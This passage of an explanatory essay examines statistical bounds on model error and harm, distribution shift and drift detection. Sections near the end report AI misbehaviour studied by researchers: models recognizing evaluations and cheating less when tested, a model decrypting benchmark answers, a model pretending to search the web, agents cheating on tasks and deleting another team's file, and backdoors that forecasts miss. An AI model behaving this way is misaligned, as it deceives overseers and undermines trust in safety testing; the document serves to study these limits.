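| Random guessing | 15.62 | 17.97 |
| Bound | 14.84 | 13.60 |
| Measured loss with the autoencoder inserted | 7.37 | 6.43 |
| Average change in loss from the autoencoder | 0.22 | 0.50 |

Both bounds are non-vacuous, but neither limits the error rate. A loss of 14.84 bits means the true token gets a probability of about 1 in 29,000, compared with 1 in 50,000 for random guessing. With smoothing at α = 0.5, even a perfect model has a loss of about 1 bit, and the loss is at least about 2 bits when the top guess is wrong. A bound would therefore have to be below 2 bits to limit the error rate, and even the measured losses are far above that.

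Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal acknowledge that applying Hoeffding's inequality directly to the frozen model would give a tighter bound. With 70,000 sequences, the Hoeffding margin for GPT-2 is only about 0.08 bits, which would put the bound below 7.7 bits. They prefer their own bound because it is meant to explain generalization through the features a model uses.

Much of their complexity term also comes from a rough count. GPT-2 used 24,399 of the 24,576 features, and their formula greatly overcounts the ways to choose the 177 unused ones. An exact count reduces the term from 7.0 to about 1.4 bits and the bound to about 9.3, but that bound still puts no limit on errors.

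They also describe the framework as a reliable safety monitor, because unfamiliar inputs activate more features. In GPT-2, English text activated 52 features on average, code 60 and random tokens 79, with standard deviations of 18 to 24, so the ranges overlap. After seeing counts of up to 3,840 in Gemma-2B, they suggest an alarm at 500 features. That alarm would never have gone off for GPT-2, whose highest count was 419. The theorem does not support the monitor, because it concerns the whole pool of features, not the number active on one input.

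### Lower loss without fewer mistakes

A drop in log loss does not always mean fewer errors. Suppose one classifier is right 90% of the time and always gives its chosen label a probability of 90%. Its log loss is 0.47 bits. A second classifier is right 95% of the time but always gives its chosen label a probability of 99.9%. It makes half as many mistakes, but its log loss is higher, at 0.50 bits, because each mistake has a loss of about 10 bits.

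Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026) analyse this trade-off in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*. They trained a small Transformer, the standard network design for language models, to tell whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones, and saved a copy every 100 training steps. On strings of the lengths used in training, copies with a lower loss tended to be more accurate, with a correlation of −0.94 between loss and accuracy. On strings of 128 bits, the correlation was positive, and the most accurate copy had one of the highest losses.

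They also prove a result about long outputs, for a broad class of Transformers that must copy a string of bits. If the model copies any prefix of some infinite string with certainty, then there are other strings that it copies wrongly with an average log loss approaching zero. Flipping one bit in a very long input hardly changes the model's predictions, so the model still writes the original bit. This mistake adds a limited amount to the total loss, which the average spreads over the whole string. If it adds 20 bits in an output of 10,000 tokens, the average rises by only 0.002 bits per token. Similarly, a long set of medical instructions could have a very low average log loss and one wrong digit in a dose.

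### Rewards that a program can check

*Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu, Alur and Kang, 2026) bounds a model's accuracy directly. In this kind of training, a program checks the model's answers, and the result is the reward. When the reward is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, the average reward is the model's accuracy. The bound is a lower limit on this accuracy, averaged over tasks from the same source and over the random choices the model makes in writing an answer. In the proof, those choices are represented by random numbers drawn independently of the model, so the answer is a fixed function of the task, the numbers and the model.

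They used Qwen3.5-4B, a language model with 4 billion weights. To keep the description short, they left those weights unchanged and trained an add-on of 3,984 numbers, each rounded to one of five levels. The add-on takes 3,426 to 7,987 bits to describe, depending on the domain.

| Domain | Training tasks | What earns the reward | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 456,285 | the right final answer | the reasoning |
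| Programming | 504,885 | passing the supplied tests | security, and behaviour on other inputs |
| General knowledge | 438,908 | an exact match with the reference answer | the explanation around the answer |
| Database queries | 2,544,390 | the same result as the reference query | the result once the data change |

At δ = 0.05, the guaranteed accuracies are 9 to 51 percentage points above the original model's measured accuracy and 6 to 11 points below that of the model with the add-on. A bound on accuracy is much closer to what a user wants to know than a bound in bits.

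The loss used in training does not have to be the loss in the bound. The add-on was trained to imitate the token probabilities of a larger, more accurate add-on, but the bound is on its accuracy. The theorem allows this because it uses only the add-on's description length and its rewards on the sample.

For database queries, Zhu and colleagues also bounded the average of a reward that is −1 for a malformed answer. They report a lower limit of 0.56, compared with a measured average of 0.64. The average reward is the share of right answers minus the share of malformed ones, so any lower limit on it also applies to accuracy. However, this reward's range is twice as wide as accuracy's, which should double the margin from about 6 points to 12 and put the limit nearer 0.52.

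All these bounds apply to the checker's verdict. Even if at least 60% of a model's programs pass their tests, every program that passes could still have a security hole. The general-knowledge tasks include medical exam questions, where a dangerous wrong answer and a harmless one both score 0.

### Labels and the harm of concern

When no program can check an answer, developers rely on a judge, which may be a group of human annotators or another model. The bound then limits how often the judge marks an answer wrong. If at most a share e of the judge's verdicts are wrong, the true error rate is at most the bound plus e. Kläs and colleagues made this kind of allowance for mislabelled stop signs. But no generalization bound computed from the judge's verdicts can give the value of e.

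Suppose a developer tests a medical chatbot on 30,000 questions and an automated judge flags none of the replies as harmful. At δ = 0.05, the rate of flagged replies is at most 0.01%. This would be true even if the judge never recognized a dangerous dose. If doctors then review 1,000 randomly chosen replies and find no harm, the rate of replies they would call harmful is at most 0.3%. The judge's 30,000 verdicts do not lower that limit without evidence about what the judge misses, and the doctors may overlook some harms too.

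The theorem applies to any bounded loss that someone can measure, such as a doctor's harm rating from 0 to 1 or the cost of an accident up to an insured maximum. A developer who quotes a log-loss bound could therefore often have bounded something more relevant to safety.

Measuring harm directly is expensive. If doctors can rate only 500 replies, the margin is 5.5 percentage points, while 30,000 automated ratings give a margin of 0.7 points. A developer may therefore have to choose between a tight bound on the automated score and a loose bound on the harm itself.

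## How often a model fails and how much harm it does

Suppose two AI agents pay a company's bills, and each makes a mistake in 1% of payments. Agent A's mistakes cost $1 each. Agent B's mistakes cost nothing 999 times in 1,000, because the recipient returns the money, but the other one costs $1,000,000. On average, Agent A loses 1 cent per payment, and Agent B loses 0.01 × 0.001 × $1,000,000 = $10, a thousand times as much.

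A bound on the error rate can't distinguish Agent A from Agent B. In a test of 10,000 payments, each agent makes about 100 mistakes, so at δ = 0.05 the test-set bound is about 2.2% for both. Recording the losses can make the comparison worse. Agent B's expensive mistake happens once in 100,000 payments, so about 90% of such tests don't include it (0.99999^10,000 ≈ 0.90). The company then records a loss of about $100 for Agent A and nothing for Agent B, and may well choose Agent B.

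### Averaging harm without a known maximum

To account for harm, we can bound the average loss in dollars. Hoeffding's inequality gives such a bound if the loss has a known maximum. *The nonexistence of certain statistical procedures in nonparametric problems* (Bahadur and Savage, 1956) showed that without a known maximum, no useful bound exists, however large the sample.

The reason is that the test can miss a rare, large loss. Suppose a procedure uses 10,000 recorded losses to calculate an upper limit on the average loss, and the limit must be correct for at least 95% of samples, whatever the distribution of losses. Let U be the limit it gives when all the recorded losses are zero. Now take an agent that loses v dollars on one payment in 100,000 and nothing on the others. About 90% of samples contain only zeros, so the procedure usually gives U. But the agent's average loss is v/100,000,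 which is above U if v is more than 100,000 × U. So for any finite U, a large enough v makes the limit wrong for about 90% of samples, when at most 5% is allowed. *Distribution-Free Conditional Median Inference* (2021) gives a short proof along these lines.

The same problem arises when the sample contains some losses. In any distribution, we can replace one payment in a million with an enormous loss. About 99% of samples of 10,000 payments would not include that loss, so a valid procedure has to allow for it even when the sample contains nothing like it. *Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?* (2020) uses this argument for changes much rarer than one in n, where n is the sample size. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* states the theorem that a confidence interval for the mean has infinite expected length if it is valid for every distribution.

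Bahadur and Savage allowed quantities that can be negative, but *Notes on The Nonexistence of Certain Statistical Procedures in Nonparametric Problems* (Chen, 2023) covers upper limits for quantities that can't be negative, such as harm. The result also doesn't depend on infinite losses. In an example from *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards (extended version)* (2024), every possible loss is finite, but the maximum is unknown.

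A clean record puts no upper limit on an agent's average loss, but data can still show that an agent is costly. If losses cannot be negative, Markov's inequality implies that the sample average is at least 20 times the true average in at most 5% of samples. If Agent B's test happens to include one expensive mistake, the sample average is $100, and the company can conclude with 95% confidence that the true average is above $5. *Finite-sample nonparametric mean tests* (2026) develops sharper tests that also need only this assumption.

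### Caps on harm

The company can set an upper limit on the average loss if it knows the largest possible loss. Suppose its account never holds more than $1,000,000. With 10,000 payments, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of about $12,200 on the average loss. If the test recorded no losses, a sharper calculation gives an upper limit of ln(20) × $1,000,000 / 10,000, or about $300. This limit is valid, but it is 30 times Agent B's true average loss and 30,000 times Agent A's.

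The cap has to limit actual losses. If the bank blocks payments above $1,000, Agent B can no longer lose more than that on one payment. If an assessor instead records every larger loss as $1,000, the recorded average is 1 cent for both agents, but Agent B still costs the company an average of $10 per payment. For harms such as deaths or a leaked pathogen design, a maximum low enough to be useful is often hard to justify.

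The company could use a limit on the standard deviation of the losses instead of the cap. If it knew that the standard deviation was at most $3,200, as it is for Agent B, the one-sided version of Chebyshev's inequality would give a margin of about $140. But if no losses occur in the test, the standard deviation measured there is zero, so the company would have to get the $3,200 limit from another source.

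Conformal risk control uses the maximum possible loss to choose a setting that limits the expected loss. Suppose the agent gives each payment a risk score and passes payments above a threshold to a clerk. For each threshold, the company averages the losses the agent would have caused on n past payments and one imaginary payment with the maximum loss. It then picks the highest threshold at which this average over n + 1 payments is at most a target α. The expected loss on the next payment is then at most α. *Conformal Arbitrage* (2025) applies this method to language models to limit the average of a safety measure.

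With 10,000 past payments and a maximum loss of $1,000,000, the imaginary payment alone adds about $100 to the average, so the method cannot guarantee less than that. Like marginal coverage, the guarantee averages over calibration samples and requires exchangeable data. It also requires that lowering the threshold never increases the loss on any payment, which fails if, for example, the clerk takes so long that a hospital does not get its medicine.

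### Quantiles and the worst cases

A company can instead bound a quantile, such as the loss that 99% of payments stay at or below, which requires no cap on losses. With 300 payments, there is about a 95% chance that the largest recorded loss is at least the 99th percentile, because the chance that all 300 fall below that percentile is at most 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05.

Other methods control several quantiles or a weighted average of them. *Occupancy-based Quantile Risk Control* (2026) reports that the original framework tends to overestimate the risk, and that a tighter successor's guarantee holds only in the limit of an infinitely large calibration set. It presents a method meant to be both tight and valid for finite samples.

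But a quantile doesn't measure how large the losses beyond it are. Agent B loses nothing in 99.999% of payments, so its 99.9th percentile loss is $0, compared with $1 for Agent A.

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average over the worst cases, such as the worst 1% of payments. It distinguishes the agents, but the unknown maximum is again a problem. CVaR is never lower than the average over all payments, so an upper limit on CVaR would also limit that average, and Bahadur and Savage ruled out such a limit when the maximum is unknown.

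| Measure | Agent A | Agent B | Can a sample give an upper limit without a known maximum loss? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate | 1% | 1% | yes |
| Average loss | $0.01 | $10 | no |
| Average loss, recording at most $1,000 per payment | $0.01 | $0.01 | yes |
| 99.9th percentile of the loss | $1 | $0 | yes |
| Average loss in the worst 1% of payments | $1 | $1,000 | no |
| Share of payments that lose more than $1,000 | 0 | 1 in 100,000 | yes |

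When losses are capped, *Conformal Risk Training* (2025) extends conformal risk control from the average loss to CVaR, the average loss over the worst cases. The guarantee again holds only for exchangeable losses that never rise as the setting becomes more cautious. The limit is also looser. For losses that cannot be negative, the average over the worst 1% is at most 100 times the overall average, so the $300 limit from the clean test becomes $30,000.

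*Adversarially Robust Control of Conditional Value-at-Risk via Rockafellar-Uryasev Conformal Inference* (2026) presents a method that adjusts the system as losses arrive, so it does not assume a stable data source. According to the paper, controlling the tail is difficult because the events that define it are observed least often. A method that learns from losses also seems unsuitable where a single loss would be unacceptable.

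As the last row of the table shows, the company can count only the payments that lose more than $1,000 and limit how often they happen, instead of averaging harm. This doesn't require a maximum loss, but someone has to show that such payments are very rare. Safety engineers do something similar when they set lower tolerable hazard rates for worse outcomes.

### Demonstrating very low rates

As in the shuttle's test, if n independent trials produce no failures, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is ln(20)/n, or about 3/n. To show with 95% confidence that million-dollar losses occur in at most one in 100,000 payments, the company needs about 300,000 payments without such a loss.

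*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) calculates how long testers would wait to see an aircraft system fail if its probability of failure on a ten-hour flight were 10⁻⁹. On average, the first failure would take about 1.1 million years with one copy of the system, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

They then examined whether developers could extrapolate from the rate at which debugging improves a program. In one experiment, removing six bugs brought a program's failure rate below 0.1% of inputs. If the trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the aircraft target, and the last of them would take about 340,000 years to appear. For the six programs in the experiment, this wait ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

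Slow systems that developers can test quickly are an exception. If a system receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected wait drops to 1.3 years. Butler and Finelli considered this irrelevant to flight control, where inputs arrive ten or more times a second.

Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion with Bayesian statistics in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993). For an observer with no prior knowledge, a program that has run for t hours without failing has an even chance of running for another t. The observer would need to see a billion failure-free hours, or about 114,000 years, before giving the program an even chance of another billion.

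Littlewood and Strigini also asked how much other kinds of evidence help. Suppose a development method has produced ten acceptable systems out of ten. If we knew nothing about the method beforehand, the chance that the eleventh system is unacceptable is 1/12, or about 8%. Running several separately written programs in parallel helps less than it would if their failures were independent, because some inputs are difficult for all of them. This is a problem for calculations like the one for the driverless train. Combining different kinds of evidence gives more confidence, but they judged that it would still fall far short of the most demanding targets.

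In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini noted that faster computers had made very long simulated tests feasible, and that the main doubt had shifted to the test equipment and the oracle, which decides whether an output is correct. They also rejected the common reading that their earlier article set a fixed limit of 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵ on the failure probability that anyone could demonstrate. In their view, the limit depends on the system and the evidence available. In 1993 they thought no program yet existed for which a proof could give practically complete assurance. The machine-checked proofs for seL4 and the 123 open-source libraries have since changed this for some precisely defined properties.

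Reliability targets have also become harder to meet. The protection system for a proposed British nuclear reactor was allowed to fail on at most one demand in a billion, a requirement a hundred times stricter than the one for Britain's Sizewell B reactor two decades earlier. The safety standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing most strongly at SIL 4, its highest safety level. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* points out that the standard also acknowledges how difficult it is to demonstrate very high reliability this way. Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, still finds that expensive analyses claiming that accidents are sufficiently improbable are "so often wrong".

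Language models seem closer than aircraft to Butler and Finelli's exception, because a developer can run many conversations at once. Judging the replies reliably is harder, as with the medical chatbot.

### Forecasting failures at scale

With enough users, even a tiny failure rate leads to many failures. OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026). Suppose each has one conversation a week with the same model. A test of one million conversations without a failure limits the rate to 3 in a million, which still allows up to 3,600 failures a week. The company would need 3.6 billion test conversations without a failure to lower that limit to one a week.

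Researchers try to forecast rare failures from smaller tests. A model may answer the same query differently each time, so a query that produced a safe answer once may still have a small probability of producing a harmful one. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measure this probability for each test query and look at how the highest value grows as the number of queries increases.

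Their forecast uses extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima. They assume that the negative logarithm of the highest probability falls by a constant factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. In this invented example, it falls by a third at each step:

| Queries | Negative logarithm | Highest probability of a harmful answer |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13.8 | 1 in a million |
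| 1,000 | 9.2 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 6.1 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 | 4.1 | 1.7% |

A developer who tested 1,000 queries would probably see no harmful answer but could still forecast the values in the last two rows. When Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast the highest probability of a harmful answer among 90,000 queries in their misuse tests, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across their main misuse experiments, about a third of the forecasts were too low.

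Those are good results for an extrapolation, but they are not upper bounds with a known confidence level. The forecast extends a line fitted to the ten highest values, and a different kind of query may not follow that line. For example, a backdoor that responds only to a secret key would not show up in these values. Jones and colleagues tested forecasts over at most a thousandfold increase in queries, all from the same source as the test queries.

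Another approach is to make rare harmful answers more common. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) describes altering a model's internal activity so that it gives harmful answers more often, then correcting for the alteration. If the altered model is 1,000 times as likely as the original to write a particular harmful answer, that answer counts as a thousandth of a failure. The method could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples.

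Testing a model with a single answer per query can be misleading. When asked once, five models with safety training gave harmful answers to between 0.3% and 17% of 313 harmful requests. After 10,000 tries per request, the models had answered between 18% and 99.5% of the requests harmfully at least once. Harmless-looking changes in wording could also shift the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude.

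The correction is right on average, but if the altered model rarely gives a certain kind of harmful answer, a small sample can miss it and make the estimate too low. The method also requires access to the model's weights and a judge that can recognize harmful answers.

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI predicted how often new models would misbehave and checked the predictions after release. They took real conversations with an earlier model, had the new model write the next reply, and counted instances of 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The predicted rates were generally within a factor of two to five of the rates in actual use. For GPT-5.4, the largest error was in predicting how often the model would use the web browser as a calculator while pretending to search. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations,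 but the actual figure was 35.2, about 21 times as high. They attribute most of this error to differences between the simulated and real environments.

For GPT-5.4, the forecasts were no more accurate overall than assuming the same rates as for the previous model, although they were more accurate for most behaviours whose rates had changed substantially. The forecasts also cover only how often a behaviour occurs, not how much harm each case does.

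Williams and colleagues acknowledge that a catastrophic failure occurring once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of one million. The chance of missing it is about 90%, the same as for Agent B's million-dollar mistake. At 1.2 billion conversations a week, the catastrophic failure would happen about 120 times weekly.

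## Where the data must come from

OpenAI's researchers blamed their worst forecast for GPT-5.4 mainly on differences between the simulation and real use. Relying on a generalization bound carries a similar risk. The bound limits the average loss over the distribution D that produced the sample, but the sample can't prove that the data in use will also come from D. If the factory replaces its camera next month, the 50,000 photographs it took this month won't reflect the change.

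### Adding the distance between two distributions

Let D′ be the distribution in use. The total variation distance TV(D, D′) is the largest difference between the probabilities that D and D′ give to any event. It is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they have nothing in common. "The classifier mislabels the part" is one such event, so its probability cannot rise by more than this distance:

risk in use ≤ R(h) + TV(D, D′).

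The inequality also holds for other losses between 0 and 1. The expected loss is the average, over all thresholds t from 0 to 1, of the probability that the loss exceeds t, and each of these probabilities rises by at most TV(D, D′).

A distance of 0.2 raises the factory's training-set bound from 10.3% to 30.3%. Without more information, no smaller correction is safe, because a new product could replace a fifth of the parts, all of which the classifier labeled correctly, and the classifier could mislabel every replacement.

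| Distance between source and use | Factory, training-set bound | Factory, test-set bound | Shuttle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.3% | 3.2% | 0.01% |
| 0.001 | 10.4% | 3.3% | 0.11% |
| 0.01 | 11.3% | 4.2% | 1.01% |
| 0.2 | 30.3% | 23.2% | 20.01% |

The tightest bounds suffer most. A distance of 0.001 hardly matters to the factory, but it raises the shuttle's limit elevenfold.

A developer who knows what has changed can often derive a much tighter bound. Suppose encounters at dusk go from 10% of the shuttle's total in summer to 30% in winter, and nothing else about them changes. The distance is 0.2, so the formula bounds the miss rate at 20%. But no kind of encounter has become more than three times as common, so the miss rate can at most triple, to 3 in 10,000. This argument fails for anything that never occurred under D, such as snow.

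D and D′ are distributions over true labels as well as photographs. If the factory's customer tightens the definition of a defect, the photographs stay the same but some of the classifier's right answers become wrong. *Lecture 2* (Tian, 2024) gives a version of the correction with one term for changes in the photographs and another for changes in the labelling. If 5% of parts that used to count as sound now count as defective, the labelling term adds 5 percentage points.

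### Why samples cannot show that the distance is small

Directly comparing how often each image appears in photographs from two months is not a reliable way to estimate the distance. Two samples of detailed photographs almost never contain the same image, so the comparison gives a distance of 1 even if nothing has changed.

More sophisticated formulas have a similar problem. Imagine that the camera can produce a trillion different photographs, all equally likely this month (a real camera can produce vastly more). Next month, either nothing changes and the distance is 0, or only a randomly chosen half of them can still occur and the distance is 0.5. If the factory takes 10,000 photographs in each month, they will almost certainly all be different. Any such collection is equally likely in both cases, so no calculation on the photographs can tell a distance of 0 from a distance of 0.5.

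However, data can show that the distance is large. If a program can tell which of two months a photograph comes from with 60% accuracy, when guessing would give 50%, the distance is at least 0.2. An accuracy of 50% doesn't show that the distance is zero, because a better program might find a difference.

### The joint-error term

The distance becomes easier to estimate if we ignore changes that the models in the class cannot pick up. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, look only at how often pairs of models disagree. Let d be the largest change in any pair's disagreement rate between the source and use. Let h* be the model in the class with the smallest sum of its error rate on the source and its error rate in use. This sum is the joint error, λ. Then

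risk of h in use ≤ R(h) + d + λ.

To see why, suppose there are two labels, as in the factory. Whenever h is wrong in use, either h* is also wrong or the two models disagree. Their disagreement rate in use is at most d higher than on the source, where they disagree only if one of them is wrong. So h's error rate in use is at most the sum of R(h), d and h*'s error rates on the source and in use.

Estimating d requires inputs but no labels. *Domain Adaptation* extends the idea to other losses and bounds the error in estimating such a distance from finite samples. These bounds can still be loose for rich classes, because they must hold for every pair of models at once. With the factory's 2¹⁰⁰⁰ classifiers and 50,000 unlabelled photographs from each month, the union bound gives a margin of error of about 24 percentage points on d.

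No amount of unlabelled data is enough to determine λ. Suppose a dull surface used to mean that a part was defective, but with a new alloy it means that the part is sound. If the photographs look the same as before, d is zero, but a classifier that was wrong on 2% of parts is now wrong on 98%. Every classifier's error rates before and after the change add up to 100%, so λ is 1. If a dull surface still meant a defect, the photographs would be the same and λ could be near zero.

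The factory could learn about λ by labelling parts from the new production run. But with about 150 labelled parts, it could compute a test-set bound for the new conditions with a margin of 10 points, and it would hardly need the theorem. The theorem is more useful for explaining when a model can carry over to new conditions than for certifying that it has.

### Clusters, drift and reactions

The i.i.d. assumption can fail even if the conditions never change, because records often come in clusters. Suppose the shuttle's 30,000 test cases were video frames from 300 encounters, with 100 frames each. If the classifier tends to miss a person in all frames of an encounter or none, a test with no misses is equivalent to only 300 independent cases. The upper limit on the miss rate then rises from 0.01% to 1%.

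Randomly dividing the frames between training and testing makes this worse. Nearly every test frame then has a near-copy in the training set, so a classifier that memorized those 300 people could pass the test and still miss a new person. Splitting passages from the same document causes the same problem. The usual remedy is to count each video or document as a single data point and keep it on one side of the split, which makes the sample much smaller.

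Conditions also drift. Lenses get dirty, suppliers change their materials, and people wear darker clothes in winter. Total variation distances add up, so if the distribution moves by at most 0.001 a day, it moves by at most 0.2 in 200 days. By then the factory's 10.3% bound guarantees only 30.3%, even though no single day looked unusual.

Some changes happen because people respond to the system. Workers who learn that the shuttle always stops may step in front of it more often and at closer range. A supplier may discover which scratches the classifier overlooks and stop polishing them out. An attacker deliberately looks for ways to make the system fail. If one person in 1,000 knows how to avoid detection and always succeeds, the shuttle's miss rate rises from 0.01% to about 0.11%.

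The classifier can also distort the data for the next bound. If workers examine only the parts it labels defective, they never record the defects it misses. A bound computed from those records would cover only false alarms.

### Models that recognize tests

A language model that can tell a test from a real conversation may behave differently because it is being tested. A bound computed from tests would then apply only to tests.

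Models are fairly good at telling evaluations from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) showed 12 models 746 transcripts, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use, and asked up to five questions about where each came from. It scored the answers by AUROC, the probability that a model rates a random evaluation transcript as more likely to be an evaluation than a random real one. Guessing gives 0.5, and the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. The newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored higher than its predecessors.

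These scores imply a minimum distance between the two distributions. Two distributions at distance t share a part with weight 1 − t. With probability (1 − t)², both transcripts come from that shared part, where the model can do no better than chance. The AUROC is therefore at most 1 − (1 − t)²/2, so a score of 0.89 requires a distance of at least 0.53. Correcting a bound for that distance would add at least 53 percentage points to it.

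That correction assumes the worst, since a model may recognize a test without acting differently. Li and colleagues measured only whether models could recognize a test when asked to. Their real transcripts came from public collections, which may not resemble any company's traffic.

The evidence on behaviour is mixed. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) put Claude Fable 5.2 in an environment designed to tempt agents into cheating. The model cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying the environment was part of a benchmark. The same line reduced the previous version's rate only from 57% to 53%. This was a few days' work on one environment, and peralice calls it very tentative. In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Hobbhahn (2025) reported that removing a model's awareness of being tested increased covert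 harmful behaviour and that adding awareness reduced it.

On the other side, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Knecht and colleagues that reasoning models behave much the same whether or not they mention being tested. This finding is inconclusive because a model can recognize a test without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that internal activity differed between test prompts and real ones in all six models it examined.

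Recognizing a test can also make a model look more capable. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes worked out which web-search benchmark it was taking and decrypted the answers.

Developers have not yet measured the effect of evaluation awareness well enough to correct for it. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, notes that Anthropic's reviewers linked test awareness to a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. But Anthropic gave little indication of whether those choices made the model look better or worse, or by how much. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations the possibility that evaluation awareness is more common than the company believes. *A Calibrated Instrument* reports that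 one outside evaluator declined to give any alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognize the test.

Building tests from real conversations, as Williams and colleagues did, should help, but it may not remove every clue that a conversation is a test. Li and colleagues had models rewrite up to the last nine messages of real conversations, and the original model's style still affected how test-like the conversations seemed.

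### Populations that are narrower than they sound

A developer can make the i.i.d. assumption true by drawing the sample at random from a fixed collection, which then becomes the population. Language-model bounds often rely on this. If a developer draws 10,000 documents at random from an archive of ten million web pages, the bound covers the model's average loss on the archive, but not its loss on pages written later or its conversations with users. A phrase such as "loss on natural text" can hide this restriction.

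Benchmarks narrow the population further because someone writes the tasks. The security startup Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 to report how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. Each figure is the mean over 25 scenarios that Gray Swan's researchers wrote. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one scenario in which an agent that had to free up space in a shared cache deleted a file that another team was still using.

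The scenarios span 11 environments, and Gray Swan runs each variant five times. More repeats would give a more precise rate for these scenarios, but would not show how an agent behaves in others. The 25 scenarios are not a random sample of everything agents do at work, so Hoeffding's inequality gives no limit on the rate across all that work. Even if they were, the inequality would add a margin of 24 points at δ = 0.05, so the 0.8% would support a limit of only about 25%.

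The tracker is much better evidence for comparing models than for predicting how often they will cheat in use, since all the models face the same scenarios and Gray Swan keeps the tasks private so that developers cannot train on them. The tracker does not present the rates as bounds on cheating in use, so a company that reads 0.8% as the chance that its own agent will cheat would be adding that claim.

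### Watching for change

While the system is running, developers can test whether data still look exchangeable. Vladimir Vovk and colleagues introduced a way to do this in 2003, using an imaginary bet against exchangeability.

Suppose the factory has a program, built from separate data, that scores how unusual each photograph looks. The factory starts with $1 of pretend money when the classifier goes into use. It ranks each new photograph by score against all earlier ones, including the calibration photographs. If the new photograph falls in the more unusual half, the factory multiplies its money by 1.5, and otherwise by 0.5. When the data are exchangeable, both outcomes are equally likely, so the bet is fair. The probability that the money ever reaches $20 is then at most 1 in 20, by Ville's inequality, which extends Markov's inequality to whole sequences.

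The factory can therefore raise an alarm when the money reaches $20, with at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false one. If a new camera puts 70% of photographs in the unusual half, the money typically grows by about 8% per photograph and reaches $20 after about 40, assuming there are many older photographs for comparison.

The guarantee limits false alarms but not missed changes. The new alloy would never trigger this alarm, because the photographs look the same and only the labels have changed. A late change is also harder to catch, because the money typically shrinks by 13% per photograph while nothing changes. After a few hundred photographs, almost none is left to bet with. The factory can start again with a new dollar, but each restart brings another chance of a false alarm.

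### Correcting for a known or limited change

If the factory knows exactly how the mix of inputs has changed, it can reweight its data. For example, if one supplier's share of parts rises from 5% to 50%, weighted conformal prediction, which Ryan Tibshirani and colleagues proposed in 2019, gives each calibration part from that supplier a weight of ten and every other part a weight of about one half. The prediction sets then keep their marginal coverage under the new mix if the weights are right and each supplier's parts are otherwise unchanged.

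After reweighting, a sample of 1,000 calibration parts, 50 of them from this supplier, is roughly as informative as 190 unweighted parts. The same weights can correct an error bound, but a single mistake can then count as 10 instead of 1, so the margin from Hoeffding's inequality is ten times as wide. For 10,000 test photographs, it grows from 1.2 points to 12. Testing more of that supplier's parts would be far more efficient than reweighting.

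The factory may know only that the change is limited. If the change is at most 0.05 in total variation distance, prediction sets designed for 95% coverage still have at least 90%. The proof is the same as for the error rate, applied to the event that the set misses the truth. Someone has to justify the 0.05 from knowledge of the production line, because samples of photographs cannot establish it.

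### Certifying only when a test passes

*Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* (2023), by Adam Klivans and colleagues, takes a different approach. The algorithm receives labelled examples from the source and unlabelled examples from use. It then either accepts and returns a model, or rejects and promises nothing. With high probability, it must meet two conditions:

- If it accepts, the model's error in use is low.
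- If the inputs in use have the same distribution as the source inputs, it accepts.

This can work without an estimate of the total variation distance. Suppose, for example, that a part is defective if its longest crack exceeds some unknown length. In the labelled data, every part is sound if its longest crack is at most 2.0 millimetres and defective if it is at least 2.1 millimetres. The true cut-off must lie between these lengths, so a classifier with a cut-off of 2.05 millimetres can be wrong only about parts whose longest crack is in that range.

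The factory then measures the cracks in 10,000 unlabelled parts from a new production line. If none of these parts falls in the gap, then with 95% confidence (δ = 0.05) at most 0.03% of all the new line's parts do, and the classifier's error rate on that line is also at most 0.03%. This holds even if the new line produces far more long cracks than the old one. If many parts fall in the gap, the algorithm rejects.

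The original definition lets an algorithm reject even after a trivial change in the inputs. *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (2024) gives algorithms that must accept whenever the total variation distance between the input distributions is at most a chosen θ. This makes the method more practical, because real data sources are never exactly alike.

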